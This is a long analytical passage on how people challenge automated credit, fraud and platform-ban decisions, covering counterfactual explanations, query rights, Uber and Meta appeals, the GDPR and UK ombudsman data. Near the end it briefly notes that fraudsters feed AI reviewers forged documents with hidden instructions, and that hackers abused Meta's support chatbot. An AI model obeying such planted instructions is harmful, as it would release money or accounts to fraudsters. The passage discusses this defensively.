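They offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses it perfectly. The proof works for a cut-off of 50% but not for the much higher ones that lenders use. Suppose 1,000 applicants each appear to have a 98% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 20 default. New evidence then shows that 500 of them are certain to repay while the other 500 have a 96% chance. With a cut-off of about 97%, the lender now refuses the second group, 480 of whom would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 20 to 480. If it earns £30 on each good loan and loses £900 on each bad one, its profit also rises, from £11,400 to £15,000.

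Appeals mostly avoid this problem, because the people who send extra evidence have already been refused. If the evidence raises an applicant's chance of repaying above 97%, reversing the refusal is very likely to be right. But the reviewer has to remember that applicants choose what to send. The freelancer will submit the new contract but probably not the email from another client who is about to leave.

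The lender's model usually can't process such evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a reviewer that it matters. This is easier in fraud cases, where a genuine invoice can nearly settle the dispute.

### How much evidence a review should require

Huang and Grote require weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. The evidence must be strong enough to trigger a review, but it need not be strong enough to overturn the decision. A person needs to show a serious possibility of error, which the reviewer can then investigate. By this standard, the German applicant's strange counterfactual might be useful after all, although it wouldn't prove that the tree's refusal of the loan was wrong.

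A low bar for review makes sense when a review costs much less than the mistake it could correct. If a call costs £10 and a wrongful freeze costs £400, as assumed earlier, a review is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 2.5% chance of ending a wrongful freeze. Where most flagged customers are innocent, being flagged is enough to justify a review, so they shouldn't have to produce evidence before a person looks at their case. The argument is weaker for a refused credit card, since the harm is usually smaller and most refusals correctly apply the lender's rule.

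Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. They describe a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired either if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. An employer that can choose which explanation to give will prefer to cite his experience, which sends him off to gain more, because citing his race would give him grounds for a complaint. A lender could likewise tell an applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, and not mention that she would also have been approved if she were white.

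Requiring companies to reveal every relevant counterfactual would be unmanageable. A non-white woman might still be refused if only her race or only her sex were different, but approved if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in seven ways, and ten can be changed in 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people choose a limited number of changes to test, with help from a trained case worker.

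### Five ways a challenge can fail

Having the right evidence doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. Stewart describes five points at which a challenge can fail, illustrated here with banking examples.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No explanation | A bank closes an account without giving a reason |
| An explanation but no evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", and the applicant can't check how it judged her history |
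| Evidence but nowhere to take it | A trader can prove a sale was genuine, but the marketplace has no appeal |
| An appeal without standards | The marketplace hears the appeal but can decide it however it likes |
| Standards without a remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves it in the file |

Rules that require companies to give reasons address only the first failure, but a person contesting a decision has to get past all five. If each failure stopped a fifth of the valid complaints that reached it, about a third would get through.

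Stewart's main evidence for the second failure is the study of 168 disputes. In the resolved cases, challengers with some evidence about the system nearly always succeeded, and those with none nearly always failed. The quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with evidence, success rates were 94% after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

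The comparison exaggerates how much evidence helps, partly because parties with strong cases are more likely to obtain it. Government agencies also obtained evidence in every resolved case they brought, and they had more money and legal power than a typical bank customer. Of the 28 cases without evidence, 17 were still unresolved.

To check the classifications, Stewart repeated 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer about evidence in 47. This shows only that Stewart was consistent, not that someone else would agree. The study's tables also give two different counts, 11 and 13, for resolved cases that lacked evidence. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

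The study is a particularly weak guide to everyday banking disputes. None of the credit cases that lacked evidence had reached an outcome, so the successful cases could not be compared with them. The study also groups credit cases with a dispute over a food-delivery company's hidden fees and another over false advertising for a "robot lawyer". It counted a settlement as a success only if it was worth at least $50,000, far more than most people lose when a bank blocks a payment.

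The only success without evidence was in California, where the state's unemployment agency had locked many people out of their benefits on suspicion of fraud. The agency reversed the lockouts after public and political pressure, which a single customer with a frozen account can't count on.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes giving affected people a right to query the system with altered information, which he calls *counterfactual interrogation*. They would choose what to test, whereas the company chooses what to include in a counterfactual explanation.

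After an adverse decision, the person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see each one's score, the score's margin of uncertainty and how it ranked against other people's. The company would have to preserve the model version that made the decision. If it didn't, a reviewer would presume in the person's favour.

Stewart suggests four results that would give grounds for an appeal:

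- a change that shouldn't matter reverses the decision
- it moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points
- it moves the rank by more than 5 points when the person is already close to the cut-off
- at least three changes produce a pattern that suggests discrimination.

The numbers are provisional. Stewart based the 15-point limit partly on informal tests in which equivalent wording moved ranks by 2 to 5 points. Regulators would have to set proper limits for each kind of system.

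Suppose a lender's cut-off is 600 and an applicant earns £15 an hour for a 40-hour week. She scores 590 when she enters her pay as an hourly rate and 606 when she enters it as £31,200 a year. The lender might argue that hourly workers have less predictable incomes, which could be a legitimate reason for the difference, but that argument is much weaker if her contract guarantees the hours. The difference in scores would therefore entitle her to an appeal, but not to automatic approval.

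The evidence a query provides depends on what the person changes. If Aisha enters her correct income and the system approves her, she has strong evidence that the refusal was wrong. If the applicant above enters the same pay in a different format and is approved, she shows that the result depended on the format, which may be irrelevant, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal. If someone enters a salary they don't earn, they learn how to get approved in future but not whether the lender misjudged them.

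### What a fraudster could learn

Direct access to fraud detection systems would be dangerous. Suppose a bank stops payments to new payees above some limit between £0 and £10,000. A fraudster could halve the remaining range with each query and find the limit to within £1 in 14 queries. The fraudster only needs to find one payment that gets through, so the danger remains even if, as Stewart argues, 50 queries reveal very little about a system with dozens of interacting features. At 50 queries per account, a gang with 20 accounts would have 1,000.

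Stewart accepts that fraud systems need different treatment. Licensed representatives would test them on the customer's behalf, after a delay, and give the customer only a summary of the findings. This would be safer, but slow and expensive for a person who needs their wages this week. Customers accused of fraud also have less use for queries. A query could tell the student who unknowingly forwarded stolen money what would have happened if the payment had been £200 smaller, but she needs to know which payment raised suspicion so that she can send the bank the recruiter's messages.

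Credit applicants can manipulate a score too, for example by opening accounts they don't need. Huang and Grote warn that people who already have advantages will find this easiest, which could increase inequality. Lenders can limit the problem by using facts that are hard to fake. Ustun and colleagues point out that using facts a person can't change makes a model harder to manipulate but can leave some applicants with no recourse.

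Companies could also cheat. A lender might program its test system to ignore applicants' names while its real system still used them, much as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and require companies to keep records that would reveal any difference between the two systems.

### Trade secrets and privacy

A single counterfactual explanation reveals only how a few facts affected one decision, so Wachter and colleagues argued that such explanations protect trade secrets. But someone who collects many of them may be able to reconstruct the model.

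Stewart's limit of 50 queries may not prevent an applicant from copying a traditional credit scorecard. A lender might add up points for ten factors, each divided into five bands. An applicant could submit one application, then change one factor at a time to each of its four other bands. After 41 queries, they would know how many points separated the bands within each factor. A model with complicated interactions would be much harder to copy.

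The lender could round the scores or reveal only whether each change reversed the decision. Either would protect the scorecard but hide smaller effects, including some that Stewart wants to use as grounds for appeal. A regulator or other trusted reviewer could see the exact scores instead, as EU law already allows when a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret.

Explanations can also compromise privacy. People often want to know whether a company treated a similar applicant better, but showing them that applicant's file would expose the applicant's finances. The company can avoid this by comparing them with an invented applicant instead. Even so, Huang and Grote warn that someone who can query a model enough times may be able to infer sensitive information. Limiting queries reduces this risk but also makes an honest person less likely to find the evidence they need.

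### The work left to the affected person

People can't test a suspicion they don't have. Huang and Grote compare this to visiting a doctor about a headache. The patient knows more about their own life than the doctor does, but may not realise which part is relevant. A case worker could ask the right questions, but would make each challenge more expensive.

Stewart proposes running a standard set of 10 to 15 tests automatically whenever someone asks for access. The company would report the results in plain language, and public services such as libraries could help people use them. Most applicants would then only have to request the report and read it. The tests would help less with unusual problems, and people with money or legal help would still get more from their remaining queries.

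Stewart expects only a small minority to use the right, citing about 8 million credit disputes a year among 200 million American consumers. That may already be an underestimate, because AI agents can now prepare complaints for people and could choose and run the tests too. This would make the right much easier to use, but would also increase companies' costs and help organised fraudsters coordinate their queries.

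Lenders can remove much of the burden on applicants by checking their decisions before they refuse anyone. They can show applicants the income and debts they have on file, ask whether anything important is missing, and run the application again with any corrections. Applicants can usually tell whether the lender has recorded the right salary, even though they may not know how a credit model works. Lenders can also check whether equally good models would have approved the person.

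## Review inside the company, by people and by AI

Someone who finds the mistake behind a refusal usually has to take it first to the company that made it. In an *internal review*, the company reconsiders its decision, using staff or software. This is normally the quickest and cheapest way to undo a wrongful exclusion, and many customers never get any further.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision, and more evidence than the alert and the score. An employee who answers the phone but can only pass a message to the fraud team is not a reviewer. A customer whose bank wiped his list of known payees and then blocked a payment to his relative will look risky to anyone who reads only the bank's records, so the reviewer has to look at what he sends in or check his older statements.

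Careful review takes time. An employee who must clear 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, which is enough to read a file but not to call someone and wait for an answer. The reviewer should also be new to the case and start without knowing the earlier conclusion. An employee who made the original decision has a reason to defend it, and even a new reviewer may doubt a genuine invoice after seeing what the fraud team concluded.

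One rough test of a review process is how often it reverses decisions, but that rate means little without an estimate of how often the first decisions are wrong. At the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts, 73% of flagged customers are innocent. If every flagged customer asked for a review and the reviewers reversed 2% of the flags, they would correct fewer than 3% of the mistakes. But the same 2% rate could be healthy at a company whose first decisions are nearly always right.

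### Two employees in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's internal review process. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decisions were final. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of Uber's risk team made the decision. Under Uber's protocols, they were to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. The two employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, and a lower court had accepted in 2021 that this was real human involvement.

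On paper, Uber's review process was better than what many bank customers get. But three of the drivers won in the appeal court because Uber had no evidence that the process had worked as described in their cases. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the result, or show that anyone had contacted the drivers to hear their side. The court also found nothing to show that the work of Uber's risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act" (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

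The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which persuaded the court that a person had really taken part. The court was deciding whether people had made the decision and what Uber had to disclose, not whether Uber was right about the fraud, so winning or losing on this point doesn't show whether a driver was guilty.

The ruling also gives companies an incentive to have an employee make the final decision, because it limits the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. When an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on software, the affected person has much the same need for an explanation but no right to one under the court's reading. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020.

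In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a separate complaint from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that the fraud suspensions counted as automated decisions because no person took part, and that they mattered because a blocked driver can't earn.

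Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review, according to the Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

If Uber's fine stands, European banks should take note of it, because an account freeze can also stop someone from earning or paying rent. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the suspensions first (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). A bank often has to stop a transfer before anyone can review it. Uber had less reason to act before a review, because a suspended driver's account doesn't usually hold stolen money.

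### Who has a legal right to human review

The Uber cases depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which bars companies from subjecting people to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

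Article 22 therefore applies to fraud flags, though a single declined purchase probably isn't significant enough to count. A bank could argue that its contract with the customer makes an automatic freeze necessary, but it would then have to give the customer access to a person afterwards. It could also rely on a national law that authorises fraud checks. Like the GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 22 doesn't protect customers that are companies.

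Companies have tried to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could say it had made no decision, and the bank could say an employee had signed the refusal. The same reasoning seems to apply to a vendor whose fraud score effectively determines which accounts a bank freezes.

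Britain has replaced Article 22 with looser rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company can now use software alone for most significant decisions without needing one of the three exceptions, but the stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health or religion. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The Act treats a decision as automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement".

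The British and EU rules give a customer with a frozen account much the same right to ask for a person to review the decision after the freeze. If an employee played a meaningful part in the first decision, neither law gives the customer a right to a second person's opinion. Atilio Andrade's first bank said that a person always had the final say. If that was true, Article 22 gave him no right to another review, even if that person was wrong.

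Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions by people as well as software, so it does not have this gap. Online platforms, except small ones, must give users free access to an internal complaints system for at least six months after removing content or suspending an account. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not fully automate. This right covers a seller banned from a marketplace over a listing, but not a bank customer, because a bank account is not an online platform. It is less clear whether it covers a seller banned over a suspicious login or payment, since Article 20 concerns action taken because of information the user provided.

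Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the Act in 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, including several about the reasons platforms give and how they handle internal complaints.

The US state of Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and has since changed it. The original version let people appeal important automated decisions, including refusals of loans and financial services, with human review "if technically feasible". It exempted most fraud-detection software unless the software was a substantial factor in such a decision. This test is sensible because it depends on how the software affects the person rather than on what the vendor calls it.

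### Whether people catch software's mistakes

A right to human review is worth little if the human always agrees with the software. Research on this is mixed, and much of the variation seems to depend on what the reviewer knows that the software doesn't.

A wrong suggestion can mislead even trained specialists who are looking directly at the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

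*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a more encouraging case. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help staff decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had some way to notice that a score made no sense, because they had spoken to the caller and could look at other records, while a bank reviewer who sees only the alert has no such information.

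People may trust software no more than they trust other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. A reviewer might therefore be no more sceptical of a fraud analyst's prediction than of the software's.

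Better models complicate the case for human review. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed people. If a 2026 fraud model is more accurate than staff at detecting fraud from a bank's records, asking an employee to review the same records could make decisions worse. An employee is much more useful for gathering new information, for example by calling the company that sent the payment.

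None of these studies involved people reviewing frozen accounts. Banks could run such a study cheaply by slipping test cases with known answers into reviewers' queues.

### What people want from an appeal

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked participants to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took (*What's the Appeal?*, 2022). Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also thought human review with a chance to take part was the fairest. They associated it with a better chance of winning, but also with dignity and with someone properly understanding their situation.

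Human oversight may not matter much to them, however. In a 2023 experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues described a loan decision to 267 people and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

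These results are compatible because applicants can't see an employee checking the software, but they can tell whether anybody answers the point they made. A bank that spends its whole review budget on checks that customers can't see may improve its decisions without making customers feel heard.

For *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal against content-moderation decisions. None made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or gave people more sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, the inconsistency of the system and the use of automation at all.

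All three studies measured opinions, which can be a poor guide to accuracy. A courteous reviewer who never reverses a decision might score well. Getting the account back matters more to an innocent customer than courtesy, so a brusque program that corrected the mistake in a minute would be better than a sympathetic employee who didn't.

### Meta's bans and appeals

Meta provides the largest current test of review by AI, and many small businesses find their customers on its platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Meta made a firmer promise in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published at the same time, which lists "the final decision" on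 those appeals among the tasks for its expert teams.

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. It never identified the post at fault. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and said she could not ask for another review. The New York Times reported her case, and The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises it.

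Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened. Another business owner reports in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026) that it took 155 days to get an account back.

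Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto, lost Meta accounts that prospective clients used to judge her work. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that she could reach only AI chatbots. Ault told CBC News that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. According to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), she then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but another chatbot closed her ticket.

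If an appeal is refused within minutes, it's unlikely that a person read it carefully, though a hurried employee could have rejected it that quickly. Hanson's week-long wait is consistent with review by a person or by software. Meta hasn't published how many appeals are decided by people, so its promise and the users' complaints are both difficult to check. Some of the people Meta bans deserve it, and news stories are much more likely to feature those who don't.

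The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered a permanent ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The board agreed with the ban. Its main complaint was that Meta acted only after the journalist had twice got employees she knew to push the matter. A slower, more cautious system would have left her worse off.

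Yet the board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who said Meta had disabled their accounts wrongly or without a reason they understood. Some said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The board concluded that an appeal is not effective if it runs the same inputs through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and people to review borderline cases first. It considers this most important when a single violation ends an account.

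American users have few options outside a company's own appeals process. Six of the disputes Stewart collected were against platforms. Stewart reports that all six failed, even though the challengers had full evidence about the system, because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability. Six cases are too few to prove much, but they help explain why internal appeals matter so much to the people a company bans. Some EU users can also go to an outside dispute body.

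### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. That is a fair answer to anyone who cites those bans as evidence against the new AI, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

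Neither of Meta's March announcements contains the 13% figure. They give narrower results, such as a fall of more than 60% in mistakes when detecting adult sexual solicitation. It is therefore unclear whether Roberts was counting only wrongful bans, the mistakes that matter most to innocent users, or also violations that the system missed.

Suppose 1,000 accounts break the rules. Human staff catch 800 of them, miss 200 and also ban 100 innocent users. Meta's claim could be true of two different versions of the AI.

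| | Human staff | AI, if a mistake is a wrongful ban | AI, if misses count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators caught | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violators missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Innocent users banned | 100 | 87 | 141 |

In the last column, total mistakes fall by 13%, from 300 to 261, while wrongful bans rise by 41%. Nothing suggests this happened at Meta, but the published figures can't rule it out. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the total could also rise because software makes more decisions. About 15% more decisions would be enough to cancel out the reduction.

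Meta's regular reports don't settle this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Meta is unusually candid for a large platform in publishing these figures, but they cover posts, not accounts or appeals, and they predate the March announcement. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

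Meta could test the claim properly by taking a random sample of accounts, some banned and some not, and giving the same cases to the AI and to its staff. Experienced reviewers from outside the enforcement teams would decide who was right, without knowing which answers were the AI's. If staff were wrong 10% of the time and the AI 8.7%, separate samples of about 8,000 cases each, a small number for Meta, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta should report wrongful bans and missed violations separately, and break them down by rule and language.

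Useful data on appeals would show how many users appeal, how long an answer takes, how often a person decides, and how many refusals turn out to be wrong when someone rechecks a sample. The Oversight Board's list of data that platforms should publish covers bans by rule, region and language, but not appeals. A platform could therefore publish everything the board asks for and still conceal that its appeals system never reverses a decision.

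### When an AI reviewer counts as independent

AI review has advantages for the person locked out. Software can read a long contract in any major language, at any hour, and answer before the rent is due. It costs so little that a company can afford to review every case, rather than only those of customers who complain loudly. It is also easier to test than human reviewers, because the company can run thousands of old cases through it and see what it gets wrong.

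An AI reviewer's consistency helps only if the AI is right. Two employees may disagree about an odd-looking account, which gives an innocent customer a second chance. If the model that flagged the account also reviews it, using the same records, the second answer will nearly always match the first. Using a model from another vendor may not solve this, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

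A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it shares the first model's blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer would wrongly suspect 5% of all honest customers. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would be wrong about 5% of the 49,900 innocent people the hypothetical bank flagged, and about 2,500 of them would stay locked out. If it shared the first model's blind spots, it might be wrong about 60% of them, and about 30,000 would stay locked out. The reviewer's overall error rate would be nearly the same in both cases, because the flagged customers are only 0.5% of the honest ones.

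The test should therefore use cases the first system is known to have gotten wrong. A bank can collect these from flags that staff or an ombudsman later reversed, though this sample will underrepresent customers who gave up. It can also add test accounts with unusual but honest histories. An AI reviewer that corrects few of these cases isn't independent of the first decision, regardless of who built it.

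New evidence probably improves a review more than a new model does. Even a very capable reviewer is likely to repeat the error if it reads a credit file containing a stranger's debt. An AI reviewer should ask the customer questions and check the answers against a source the first system didn't use. It should reach its own conclusion before seeing the original score, and it must be able to reverse the decision. The bank shouldn't let the fraud team adjust the reviewer to keep reversals low.

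Fraudsters will try to exploit that authority by sending the AI reviewer forged invoices and documents with hidden instructions. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A bank can limit the damage by letting the software release only undisputed money.

For now, it may be best to let software reinstate people but allow only a person to refuse them. Suppose 10,000 innocent and 10,000 guilty customers appeal. Human reviewers cost £10 a case and reinstate 70% of the innocent and 5% of the guilty. An AI reviewer costs almost nothing and reinstates 60% of the innocent and 3% of the guilty.

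| Who reviews | Innocent reinstated | Guilty reinstated | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 7,000 | 500 | £200,000 |
| AI only | 6,000 | 300 | Almost none |
| AI first, then people before any refusal | 8,800 | 785 | £137,000 |

The last row assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI leaves to them as on the rest. They would probably do somewhat worse, because those cases are harder. The arrangement also lets more guilty customers back in, so it is better suited to accounts that a bank can watch and freeze again than to payments it can't recover. The employee also has to make a real decision. If staff simply approve whatever the software left unresolved, the bank's review will have the same flaw as the one by Uber's risk team.

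Even a very good AI reviewer would be independent only of the first decision, not of the company. The company that chose the fraud model would also choose the reviewer and write its instructions, and it would lose very different amounts from blocking a legitimate customer and from letting fraud through. An internal reviewer, human or AI, is also badly placed to decide that the company's rule is indefensible.

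## Independent review and what it can put right

In an *independent review*, somebody outside the company, such as an ombudsman, dispute body, regulator or court, reconsiders the company's decision. These reviewers don't answer to the company's managers, and some can order the company to change its rules. But few people who lose an account get such a review, and many who win receive an apology and a small payment instead of getting the account back.

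### What appeal statistics can show

Suppose a bank shuts out 100,000 people in a year. An ombudsman hears complaints from 2,000 of them and reverses the bank's decision in 600 cases. The *uphold rate*, the share of decided complaints in which the reviewer finds for the complainant, is 30%.

If the ombudsman was right every time, the bank wronged at least 600 of the 100,000 people, or 0.6%. The full error rate depends on the 98,000 who never complained. If *s* is the share of them whom the bank wronged, then

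error rate = (600 + 98,000s) / 100,000.

| Share of silent people wronged | Error rate across all exclusions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 73% | 72% |

The appeal data are consistent with every row. A bank could quote the 0.6% and a campaigner the 30%, and neither could prove the other wrong. The last row uses the share of innocent people among those flagged by the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts.

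Guilty people have little reason to complain, so *s*, the share of uncontested exclusions that are wrong, could be well below 30%. But innocent people also stay silent if they don't know about a fraud marker, can't prove their story or have already opened an account elsewhere. An outside reviewer could estimate *s* by investigating a random sample of uncontested exclusions. If 20 out of 400 turned out to be wrong, *s* would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The reviewer would have to contact the people excluded, because the bank's files may contain the mistake.

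Changes in the uphold rate, the share of complaints the ombudsman decides in the customer's favour, are also hard to interpret. Suppose the ombudsman would normally uphold 600 of 2,000 complaints, or 30%. If the bank starts correcting its clearest mistakes itself, and 400 of the 600 people who would have won no longer need the ombudsman, the ombudsman upholds 200 of 1,600 complaints and the rate falls to 12.5%. The rate would also fall to 12.5% if those 400 people gave up instead.

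### The British ombudsman's record

The Financial Ombudsman Service is free for customers, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Customers have to complain to the firm first. They can go to the ombudsman if they dislike the answer or have heard nothing after eight weeks, as Lipson explains.

Lipson also obtained figures on account closures and fraud markers for 2022-23. The ombudsman service received at least 1,389 new complaints about closed current accounts and upheld 25%. It received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas, which runs the UK's shared fraud database, and upheld 31%. The service warned that it hadn't checked these counts as thoroughly as its published data. Complaints mentioning Cifas had fallen over the previous five years, while the share upheld had stayed fairly steady.

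About 31% of the 1,155 complaints succeeded, or about 360. In 2022 Cifas members recorded 70,000 markers for "misuse of facility", the category that accuses the account holder, so successful complaints equalled about 0.5% of a year's accusations. This is a rough minimum, since some complaints concerned older markers and others may have mentioned Cifas only in passing.

Newer figures don't isolate account closures. *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 complaints in 2025/26 and upheld 30%, compared with 34% the year before. For January to March 2026, the service reports uphold rates of 28% for current accounts, 24% for business current accounts, 26% for e-money and 27% for credit records. These categories also include complaints about fees, poor service and scams. Fraud and scams made up 18,900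 of the year's 32,900 current-account complaints, and many of those customers were presumably victims who wanted a refund. The new rates therefore can't show whether people contesting a closure do better or worse than they did in 2022-23.

The fall from 34% to 30% doesn't show that firms improved, either, because the mix of complaints changed between the two years. In April 2025 the service began charging professional representatives to bring cases, and complaints about motor finance and unaffordable credit cards then dropped sharply.

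The service counts a complaint as upheld if it ended in "a change in outcome in favour of the complainant", so an extra £50 for rudeness counts as much as the removal of a fraud marker. A firm can also win because it has already paid enough, as in Mrs R's case about the repeated holds on her company's money, which she lost after NatWest had paid £500.

The service now resolves almost half of its cases within three months. After the firm's eight weeks, a customer could easily wait five months in total. A decision that late may still help someone with a six-year fraud marker, but it is far too slow for someone who can't access their wages.

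### Evidence that removed two fraud markers

Mr B opened an account with Monese, a payment app, in March 2025. Two people sent him £250 and £170, and he moved the money to another bank as soon as it arrived. They then reported him for fraud, over concert tickets and a driving-test fee. Monese closed the account and recorded a marker against him. Mr B said friends had been repaying cash loans, but he had no record of lending them anything, and an investigator at the ombudsman service sided with Monese.

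Mr B lost at first, but won when he asked for an ombudsman to review his complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5778011* depends on messages between Mr B and the person who had sent £170. The messages didn't mention a driving test, and their tone suggested to the ombudsman that the fraud reports may have been malicious. Monese argued that Mr B had made the messages up, because some had no timestamps, the replies came too quickly, and neither person asked what a Cifas marker was. The ombudsman thought quick replies were normal.

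She wasn't fully convinced by his story, however, and suspected that the supposed friends were involved in something improper. But she concluded that suspicion could not justify a marker, because Cifas's rules require clear and rigorous evidence. Monese had to remove the marker, but she didn't order any compensation. The result depended heavily on who had the burden of proof, since Mr B never proved that he had lent the money. Screenshots may also carry less weight in future, because AI makes a convincing conversation easy to fake. Reviewers will probably need to see the original messages on the phone.

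Santander lost the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN-5946650* because it had skipped a step. Mr G applied to the bank for a loan in July 2024. His name and other details matched those in fraudulent applications to other firms, so Santander rejected his application and recorded a marker for false identity. When he complained, the bank asked him to bring identification to a branch, and he refused.

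The ombudsman understood why Santander was worried, but found that the bank had relied entirely on other firms' information and never properly checked whether this application was genuine. By then Santander seemed to accept that it was. The ombudsman told the bank to remove the marker and pay £200 for the distress and inconvenience, including difficulty with a remortgage.

A bank that wants to accuse a customer needs evidence about that customer. Halifax, which won its dispute with Mr O over a marker, based its suspicion on his own tax documents, whereas Santander relied only on a resemblance to other people's cases.

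The ombudsman can make a bank remove a marker and still let it close the account. In a case Lipson found, the bank was justified in closing a woman's account after suspicious payments, but had to remove the marker because it had not shown that she was complicit in fraud. The student who unknowingly forwarded stolen money could expect a similar result. Someone the ombudsman refused to help could still sue, but Tim Thomas, the lawyer who represents people with markers, called that "extremely expensive".

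### Two frozen accounts in New Zealand

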